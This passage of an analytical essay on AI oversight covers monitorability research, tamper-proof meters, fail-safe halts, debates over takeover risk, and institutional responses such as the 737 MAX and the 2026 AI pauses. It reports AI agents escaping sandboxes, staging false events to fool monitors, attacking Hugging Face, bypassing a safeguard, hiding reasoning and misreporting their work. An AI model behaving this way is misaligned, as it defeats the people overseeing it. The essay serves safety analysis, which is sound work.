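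UK AISI reached a similar view from its own tests. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might degrade. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

One result bears directly on whether models need to write out their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that researchers estimated would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, but they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

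Other work suggests that developers can slow or partly reverse the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes training models to write informative reasoning. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately degraded, and improved it in undamaged ones. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that training models to reason more briefly mostly preserved monitorability, with larger losses where the training shortened the reasoning more.

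These results are evidence against the idea that capable models inevitably become opaque. However, a model trained to inform its monitor is still trained to produce text that scores well, so it may learn to be informative on the training problems but not in situations where disclosure would put it at a disadvantage.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring a model's reasoning as a chain of five conditions, one of which is that the reasoning must reveal more than the model's actions do. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* had argued that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, but in one AISI simulation, access to the reasoning made the monitor worse. Exame reports that the monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra, missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only a log of actions, and 51%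 when it also read the full reasoning.

OpenAI has not published the number of cases or an explanation. AISI warns that models from one family may share blind spots. A plausible justification may also have led the monitor to excuse what it saw. Help Net Security describes a similar problem with human reviewers, who tend to accept an agent's stated intent when the agent provides an explanation with the code.

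An inexpensive precaution is to run two monitors, one that sees only the actions and one that also sees the reasoning, and to respond to an alarm from either. In AISI's simulation, the pair would have missed a violation only if both monitors had missed it, so the combined miss rate could not have exceeded 19%. The drawback is that the false alarms of both monitors add up.

### Measuring effects from outside

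A safety engineer would rather measure a system's effects, such as payments made or data sent, than depend on its account of itself. According to Inc. Russia, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, prefers detailed network logs to AI monitors because, he warns, a model may suspect that another model is watching and try to deceive it. He also says neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had monitored its network carefully enough.

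Monitoring a model's actions is not enough if the monitor has to judge whether they look suspicious. In another AISI experiment, a monitor read only the actions of models trying to leave a simulated sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2, running without its usual safeguards, escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. 凤凰网科技 reports that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

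A meter at the boundary avoids that judgement. If a sandbox should send nothing to the internet, a counter on the outgoing cable only has to detect whether anything was sent. The method is less useful for an office assistant that sends email all day, because most of the traffic is legitimate and someone has to decide which messages are harmful. Measuring effects therefore works best when bounded actuators already limit the system to a short list of permitted effects.

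The meter also has to be a sensor that the AI cannot write to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents staged false events inside the sandbox, which the monitoring system then recorded accurately. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the log on a separate machine with its own passwords and sending data to it through a one-way link, such as an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An agent can then change the reading only by changing its real effects or by breaking into the recorder some other way.

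Some companies monitor the model's internal activity instead. OpenAI's monitoring begins with small classifiers that inspect this activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. Goodfire, a company that sells similar tools, argues that internal signals are harder to fake than outward behaviour. That seems plausible, but the model still produces those signals, and training could change them as it changes the text.

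| Reading | How the system could influence it | What operators have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | It writes the summary | The agent's honesty |
| Written reasoning | It writes the text, though it may need the text for hard tasks | That the text includes what matters |
| Internal activity | It produces the activity | That training has not taught it to hide the pattern |
| Records from inside the sandbox | It can stage events | That the recorded events really happened |
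| An outside meter, or the other party's records | It has to change its real effects or break into the recorder | The recorder's isolation, and the list of effects to look for |

Only the last row requires no trust in the system. It counters premise 5 for any effect the meter can measure, because the meter responds once a deceptive agent acts. This may be too late to prevent irreversible harm, so the meter has to detect an early step, such as the first connection to an outside computer. Premise 4 (the search for gaps) still applies to the recorder and to effects that nobody thought to measure.

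### Stopping when the signal stops

Knight's router kept trading while its monitoring tool fell behind. Many gas cookers, by contrast, supply gas only while a sensor detects a flame. The flame heats the sensor, which produces a current that holds the gas valve open. If the flame goes out or the sensor breaks, the current stops and a spring closes the valve, whether or not the fault has been diagnosed.

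Applied to an AI agent, the rule would let it act only while an outside monitor keeps renewing its permission. Overloading or disabling the monitor would stop the agent instead of freeing it. This requires no trust in the agent, as long as it cannot forge the renewal or reach the switch. OpenAI's rule for critical alerts partly meets this standard, since staff have to clear the alert for the activity to continue. But it applies only after an alert, so if the monitor fails silently, the agent keeps running.

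Missing reasoning could also count as a lost signal. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks, at the highest reasoning settings, contained no written reasoning. An operator could block any high-risk action that has no written reasoning before it. This would not catch misleading reasoning, so the outside meter would still be necessary.

The rule also produces unnecessary stops. If a company runs 1,000 monitors and each fails once every three years, it will halt something about once a day. Staff who are losing work will want a way to override the halt, and each override recreates the conditions at Knight. Engineers can reduce the number of stops by installing three sensors and halting only when two drop out, provided the three don't share a power supply or a network connection. Like any automatic halt, the rule also needs a safe state to stop in or a simpler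 controller, like Sha's, to take over.

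## Does experience with weaker systems carry over to stronger ones?

Most safeguards improve with use. OpenAI, for example, changed its sandboxes, monitoring and alert rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Developers who use incremental deployment plan for this kind of learning. They release a system in steps and widen the release only after experience with the previous step. This is the engineers' main answer to premise 6 (no second try), because it gives people many tries. But the lessons must also apply to the next, more capable system, and premise 5 (misleading tests) is a reason to doubt that they will.

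### Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's list of lethalities, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that developers can learn a lot from failures before the first critical try at alignment. He accepts that they have to get alignment right on that try, and that powerful AI systems have a good chance of disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. But he says Yudkowsky often conflates having to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn from earlier failures.

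Deception is a hard case for this view, since a system that hides its goals also hides the problems they would cause. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception itself in advance. If they solve it, they can then see the other problems and work on those, and if they never do, the later problems make no difference to the outcome.

Christiano also doubts that a strong system could keep its abilities secret. Developers constantly train systems to do impressive things, and this training selects against any system that holds back. A system that can invent revolutionary technology will therefore follow one that did something slightly less impressive. This makes it less likely that a system's abilities will surprise its developers, but its goals still could. Christiano accepts that, above some level of ability, systems with a very wide range of goals would all do well in training, because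 doing well preserves their influence.

Weaker systems may also help with alignment research. Christiano expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will greatly speed up alignment research too, and he notes that in virtually every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. However, developers don't have to use what they learn, because a company can build valuable products without solving alignment. Christiano thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder.

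### A mock dictator

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into Before, when an AI system can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, and After, when it would succeed if it tried. A supplement to their book, which a reader reproduced in the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), compares the problem to choosing a dictator. People considering a man called Bob as dictator of their country might first make him mock dictator of a town. He may behave well there because the townspeople are watching and can still get rid of him, so his good behaviour would be poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

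Researchers could test a weak system by trying to make it believe that it had a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the result would apply to a stronger system only if the researchers had a theory of how a system's thinking changes as it becomes more capable, which they could not test under real conditions until a system was able to take over.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky thinks ordinary science could solve alignment with a century and unlimited retries. He compares today's methods to the sigmoid, a complicated function that most neural networks used for decades, although it passes training signals poorly through many layers. A simpler function, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, works far better, but researchers took decades to find and adopt it. He therefore agrees that experience helps, but expects developers to have too little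 of it when the critical try arrives.

### Many Bobs

Boaz Barak, who by then worked on safety at OpenAI, objects in the 2025 post that there will be many Bobs between the town and the country. One does an intern's work, a later one manages a team, and others might run a real town and then a province. A takeover without warning would require all of them to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak does not expect AI to be safe by default. If people fail, he thinks they will have "had many shots and missed them all", with larger failures along the way.

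One reply under the post argues that even if progress is smooth, there is still a boundary between mistakes people can learn from and those where "failure kills the observer". *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a similar exchange about the book, argues that a weaker system's failed takeover might be informative but would not give anyone experience with a system strong enough to succeed.

Another of Barak's readers gives a numerical example of how behaviour could change suddenly while ability rises smoothly. Suppose a system's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day. The system knows its chances and acts only when they reach 23%, so it behaves perfectly for 22 days. If its developers trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18%, and they will probably stop it and learn from the attempt. The same trick on a system that waits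 for 99% would expose it only when its real chance was 94%.

Barak answers that many copies from several companies will be running, and some would probably give themselves away. If each of 1,000 copies had a 1% chance of acting too early, the chance that all of them waited would be about 0.004%. This assumes the copies err independently, but identical copies may well make identical decisions. Barak also finds it implausible that an early model would care only about taking over and identify with later models closely enough to wait for them.

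One commenter asks what happens if every deceptive system above a certain ability can hide its deception reliably, but only much more capable systems could take over. Researchers could then study only the systems that hide it badly, which may differ from the others in important ways. When testing systems just below the ability needed to hide reliably, they could not tell whether a training method had removed the deception or only made it better hidden. Barak agrees that this is among the most difficult things to study, but still expects useful results from current models, possibly including evidence that the problem is getting worse.

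A commenter in the same discussion wrote that he would expect several chances to learn if AI systems were repeatedly caught scheming against their own company, trying to seize its data centre or trying to win its leaders' trust, before any system could succeed. He did not expect such incidents, so whether they occur would be close to a test of the dispute.

The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 partly meet the commenter's condition and are evidence for Barak's view that large failures come before fatal ones. But the agents were trying to pass a test and did little to deceive people, so the fact that they were caught is weak evidence that systems with a plan against their developers would also be caught in time.

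### Aircraft and demons

In *AI Alignment is the Default*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker says he thinks people can manage AI as they manage aircraft. He writes that no grand theory explains why aeroplanes crash. When metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators require engine inspections. Engineers also test aircraft, build in redundancy and watch for deviations before anything crashes. Decker expects developers to patch AI systems in the same way, and doubts that anyone can learn much about systems that do not yet exist.

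Scott Alexander replied in his blog post *Nicholas Decker In Hell* (2026), in which slow-witted demons enslave Decker. They beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and after a while he stops doing either. Encouraged, they plan to make a million copies of him and give the copies super-strength. The demons' good safety record depends on their being able to punish him.

Alexander argues that metal fatigue does not respond to inspection, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face read a paper to work out how a grader would judge them. These agents had also been through ordinary alignment training. In a footnote he mentions contrary evidence from a few studies, which suggest that bad behaviour learned on automatically graded tasks does not immediately spread to other kinds of task. If so, patches may be more useful than the demons' beatings, and the attack is weaker evidence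 about how such models behave elsewhere.

### What clean trials can show

Aviation does not rely on trials alone either, because even without deception, clean trials only put an upper limit on the failure rate. After *n* independent runs without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, so the 3,000 clean trials support a limit of one failure in 1,000. At a million runs a day, that limit still allows 1,000 failures a day.

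The rule also explains why engineers like to release systems in stages. If each stage has ten times as many runs as the one before, a stage with no failures means that the next should produce no more than about 30 on average, whatever its size. An online shop can tolerate 30 lost orders and fix the cause. But the limit never reaches zero, however many runs succeed, so releasing in stages offers much less protection against a failure that nobody could survive. The count also starts again with each new model, unless there is some reason to think that the new model fails no more often than the old one.

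*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies this kind of reasoning to an aircraft system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, or about once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years to see one copy fail. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but the cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

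Butler and Finelli also examined whether repairing each fault as it appears would meet the aircraft standard sooner. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, a flight program that ran ten times a second would need 23 repairs to meet the standard, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Engineers learn from failures, so they learn more slowly as failures become rarer.

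Testing takes much less time for systems that act rarely. If a program handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would fall to 16 days. Butler and Finelli consider this estimate optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to test. It also offers little help with AI agents that take millions of actions a day.

Littlewood finds in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can justify only fairly modest claims about reliability. A standard quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives no guidance on predicting reliability from records of how the software was developed, because no available method gave trustworthy results.

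Aviation therefore relies heavily on design. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that life-critical aircraft computers need mathematical proofs, and that engineers must limit the number of interacting parts so that the analysis is feasible. Aircraft also have backups that work differently from the main system, as on the Boeing 777, and crews who can take over. Nobody can yet provide such a proof for a large neural network, but developers can provide one for a spending limit or a switch, which is a reason to trust those parts more than the model's test record.

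### When the model recognises the test

Butler and Finelli assume that a program fails at the same rate on every input, and warn that reliability is even harder to measure if the rate varies. Premise 5 describes the worst kind of variation, in which the failures stop during tests. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness, or how often a model shows that it recognises a test, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

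A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. But suppose it hides its failures whenever it recognises one. At the 20.6% recognition rate in that experiment, 3,000 clean runs would count as about 2,400, and the limit on the failure rate would loosen only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 800. At 99% recognition, the same runs would count as 30, and the model could fail in as many as 1 in 10 ordinary runs. The tenfold rise is more worrying than the 20.6% level, as is the possibility that a model recognises tests without showing it.

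### Are the steps small?

Christiano's and Barak's arguments both depend on each system being only somewhat more capable than the last. The most widely used measure of such increases in capability is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The first four values here come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and the last two from its later measurements.

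| Model | Date | Time horizon | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 17 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | At least 1.3 |

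The values are not fully comparable. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5 lost the full 20%, the next step in the table was a factor of 2.8 instead of 2.3. The table also leaves out many models, especially between the first two rows. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can tell from this measure how large the most recent steps have been.

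On this evidence, the steps between successive models in 2025 and 2026 were moderate, but they came quickly. When Barak argued that there would be sizeable gaps between an AI as good as a top hacker and one as good as a top national agency, he assumed that time horizons quadruple every year. By METR's January figures, they had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or grown by a factor of about 17 a year. Later estimates by UK AISI and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months, or a factor of eight a year. At these rates, the gaps would be a third to a half shorter than Barak expected, and people would have less time to study each model.

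A moderate gain in ability can also greatly increase what a system can get away with. Suppose an attack has ten stages that must all work. A system that manages each stage 80% of the time completes the attack in about 11% of attempts. At 95% per stage, it succeeds in about 60%. A system that tried at the lower level would usually fail and leave evidence, which supports Barak, but a system that waited until it reached the higher level would leave no such evidence beforehand.

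One model's results can be a poor guide to the next one's. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people install. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. Sol's results had shown that the behaviour existed, but a developer who expected a similar rate from Astra would have underestimated it by a factor of almost five.

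In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, by contrast, Astra got about half as many serious flags as Sol. But it got more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, according to the security company Socket's analysis, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (2026). In one flagged case, Astra changed a script to get around a safeguard on a live system. At a million tasks a day, its rate of 34 flags in 54,218 tasks would still mean more than 600 serious flags a day.

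The two results are compatible because the tests put the models in different situations. Together they suggest that developers have to repeat the whole range of tests for every model, since neither good nor bad results reliably carry over from one model to another.

Ajeya Cotra was one of the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face. In a passage Alexander quotes, she says the attack feels more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is a personal judgement about something nobody can measure, but if she is even roughly right, few steps remain before a takeover.

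### Public release and internal use

Incremental deployment usually means widening public access, but a model can act inside its developer's systems before any customer uses it. The unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face ran as tens of thousands of agents in a single evaluation, so it was already operating at large scale before public release.

When a company decides not to release a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, the decision protects customers but doesn't limit what the model does inside the company. Barak accepts that it would be risky if companies faced no competition and used their best models only internally. Outsiders would then learn little from the early steps, even if the developer took them carefully.

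Developers could apply the same method to their own use of a system. They could begin with a few copies and no network access, then add copies, tools and permissions one at a time, with someone outside the research team approving each increase. This would slow their research, and a developer competing with others has a strong reason to skip steps that customers never see.

### Which failures the steps reveal

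Moving in small steps works well against the uncounted variables of premise 1, provided that someone measures the real goal separately. As the factory's software moved money into output, the owner's true value rose slightly before it fell. An owner who moved in small steps and checked the air and the machines could stop soon after the peak, while one who jumped straight to the software's top-scoring plan would take the whole loss at once. The same applies to premise 2 if the measurement is independent of the score the system optimises.

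Building stronger systems in steps also reveals frequent faults, clumsy deception and misbehaviour that a system has no reason to hide. AISI describes its tests as a way to find new behaviour under controlled conditions, before more capable models are in wide use. OpenAI learned lessons of this kind from the attack on Hugging Face and could use them afterwards, so premise 6 did not hold for that failure. Building in steps reveals much less about very rare faults, and about how often a known fault will occur in the next model.

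The failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most may not appear at any step before the system can win, because until then the system has no reason to show it. Christiano and Barak give good reasons to expect that some earlier systems will misjudge when they can win and reveal themselves, but developers cannot count on this. To guard against this failure, developers need protection that does not depend on the system's past behaviour, such as a bounded actuator or a verified backup, in place before the step that would test it.

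## Do institutions act on warnings in time?

Someone has to insist on that protection and stop the work if it is missing. Many engineers expect institutions to do this. They believe a manager, regulator or court can halt a machine whatever it does. For that to work, someone must learn of the danger, have the authority to act, gain more than they lose by acting, and act faster than the harm grows. If each condition held four times out of five, independently of the others, all four would hold about 41% of the time.

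### The Boeing 737 MAX

LeCun and Decker both offered aviation as a model for making AI safe, so a failure by aviation's institutions is a hard test of this reply. In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The *Final Committee Report* of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which its Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, traces how warnings did not reach people who could act on them.

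The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on only one. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the pilots could no longer recover.

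Some people at Boeing had known of the danger for years. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2015 an employee asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. The next year Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed, but did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if something failed.

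The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), delegates part of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer, who act as the FAA's representatives. At least four of these representatives knew about the 10-second result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they felt undue pressure.

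Boeing also had a financial reason to play MCAS down. If the FAA made pilots train for the MAX in a simulator, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft, which could have cost it nearly $400 million. Employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and training. Hours after managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to remove the system from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know it had been made more powerful.

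An audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

By December 2018 the FAA had estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. If those crashes were spread evenly over 30 years, the chance of at least one in the next five months would be about 19%, though the chance would have been lower at first because the fleet was still small. The FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, and said it lacked the data to justify grounding them. The second crash followed in March 2019. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU, Canada and others had already done so.

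From then on, the institutions worked much better. American airlines could not fly the MAX for 20 months. Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it used both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly, and it reversed its position on simulator training. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded the affected aircraft the next day, although nobody had died. But the inspector general still lists two of the audit's 14 recommendations as open, including one on how to certify new technology in an old aircraft model.

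This case shows engineers that one of the world's most experienced safety institutions missed a simple fault for years and then hesitated when it had the numbers. It could recover because the loss was bounded. Each crash killed the people on board but left the regulators, the investigators and the rest of the fleet intact, and an aircraft on the ground is safe.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies also voluntarily stopped work after warnings in 2026. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The two-week pause covered training meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said that month that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training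 environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

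The pause was useful because the search found gaps, but OpenAI itself decided when to end it. OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out less trivial routes. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched all of those weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

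Both the FAA and OpenAI acted much faster after a serious failure than before it.

| Case | First clear warning | Halt | Time between | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | FAA estimate, December 2018 | 13 March 2019 | About three months | A crash that killed 157 people |
| 737 MAX 9 panel | 5 January 2024 | 6 January 2024 | One day | No further accident |
| OpenAI's test agents | 26 May 2026 | 19 July 2026 | 54 days | The attack on Hugging Face |
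| OpenAI's research model | 20 September 2026 | 20 September 2026 | Less than a day | Limited internet access |

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October is stronger evidence for the reply than the 11-day pause, because stopping a finished product costs more. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what work it had done.

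OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. On most alignment tests the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. The new model may still be a large improvement on the cancelled one, but the delay did not produce a model that was clearly safer than GPT-6 Astra.

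The cancellation also shows only that a company will stop when a fault would bother its customers. Customers don't want to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI would have much less commercial reason to stop over a danger that customers can't see.

### Competition

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it handles risks from its models. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

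There is a reasonable argument for pausing only with a significant lead. If a careful company stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one may build the most capable system. But if every company adopted this rule, nobody would pause in a close race.

Suppose two evenly matched companies find the same flaw in their models, and carrying on would cost each an expected $50 million in damage. Pausing would cost each $20 million in lost work. If only one pauses, it also loses $80 million of business to the other.

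- If neither pauses, each loses $50 million.
- If both pause, each loses $20 million.
- If one pauses alone, it loses $100 million, and its rival comes out $30 million ahead.

Both companies prefer a joint pause to no pause. But each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so a promise to pause together is unlikely to last unless someone can punish a company that breaks it. The calculation leaves out any harm to outsiders. Including that harm would make a pause more valuable to society but not to the companies.

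Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a market much like this one. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, and said the model beat Anthropic's best on one test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Both companies had earlier said it would make sense to pace development. The pauses in August and September show that competition does not always prevent companies from pausing, but all the pauses were short, and the companies that paused expected to keep competing.

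### Rules from outside the companies

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as one page long and voluntary. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, lists its four layers of oversight. Under the accord, companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks both, and an independent board committee reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

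This could help with the first condition, because an auditor may discover what managers have missed. It helps less with the second, because the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and the only body in it that can order repairs is a committee of the company's own board. The company also hires the auditor. Boeing's representatives had a similar conflict of interest, although an outside auditor with several clients has less to fear from any one client than an employee has from an employer.

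By December the accord had some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, but there is no stated penalty for missing one.

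The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, has more authority. It is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. A new federal task force is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. Such measures could change the calculation in the example above by making companies pay for harm to others. But they usually take effect after the harm, so they help prevent it only if companies expect to pay.

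The European Union comes closest to having the power to stop a model from being used. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require its maker to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover. These rules bind every company that sells in Europe, so obeying them puts a company at less of a disadvantage to its rivals. But the power to take a model off the European market does little to control a model that its developer uses only internally.

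Illinois has passed a law under which audits of AI developers will begin in 2028. If models keep improving at their recent pace, the first auditors will examine very different systems from those that prompted the law.

### Investigating AI incidents like air accidents

Institutions also need to find out why something went wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. A METR report in May had already documented 44 such incidents at major developers.

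An investigation would first establish what the agents did, whether they tried to deceive people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause, for example by searching the training data for cases where similar behaviour was rewarded. Investigators would need to interview staff, read complete transcripts and run the models themselves. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but its August investigation at OpenAI took six days.

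Air-accident investigators have two advantages over METR. International rules require the country where an aircraft crashes to investigate, so investigators don't depend on an invitation from the manufacturer. The purpose of the investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators also have flight recorders that the aircraft's software can't rewrite, whereas METR worked from transcripts that OpenAI supplied and that contained events the agents had staged.

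AI investigators do have one advantage over air crash investigators. If they have access to the model, they can put it in the same situation as often as they like and change one detail at a time. However, the model may recognise the reconstruction as a test, which is the problem described in premise 5 (misleading tests).

Aviation also shows why companies should log incidents that end well. The day before the first MAX crash, the same aircraft had the same fault. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to use two switches to cut power to the system, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next day's crew lacked information that could have saved them. Similarly, the leaders who handled OpenAI's incidents in early July had not learned of the agents' message board.

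Investigations are slow even in aviation. Indonesian investigators published their final report almost a year after the first crash and more than seven months after the second. The report could help prevent a third crash, but someone would have had to stop the flights before the investigation finished to prevent the second.

### What a late correction is worth

Working institutions answer premises 1 and 2 (uncounted variables and imperfect measures) well, because someone who measures the damage and has the authority to act can stop the system and change its objective. They also help against premises 3 and 4 (useful means and the search for gaps), since a system that has broken out of its sandbox still runs on computers that somebody can switch off. This works only while the system can't copy itself elsewhere or persuade the people in charge to leave it running.

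Premise 5 is harder for them to answer, because if it holds, there may be no warning to act on. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests revealed its faults. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If that continues, even a company willing to stop could miss the faults that would give it a reason to.

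How much it matters that institutions act late depends on premise 6 (no second try). The FAA's estimate for the MAX was more than 2,900 further deaths, and 157 of them happened before the grounding. By that estimate, stopping after the second crash still prevented roughly 95% of the expected loss. If the second crash had destroyed everyone's ability to ground the aircraft, a plan to stop afterwards would have prevented none of the remaining deaths.

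Many AI failures will be of the first kind, like the attack on Hugging Face. But an institution that learns mainly from failures can't choose which kind comes next. If one serious failure in ten were beyond recovery, and an institution needed five failures to learn enough, it would have a 59% chance of recovering from all five.

An institution can act earlier if those who want to keep a system running must show that it is safe, instead of others having to show that it is dangerous. The FAA kept the MAX flying because it lacked the data to justify a grounding. Under a rule that required data to justify continued flight, the same uncertainty would have led it to ground the aircraft in December 2018, before the second crash. Such a rule will also stop some safe systems, and stopping is expensive. The MAX grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion directly. How many needless halts are acceptable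 depends on how likely it is that nobody can correct the next failure.
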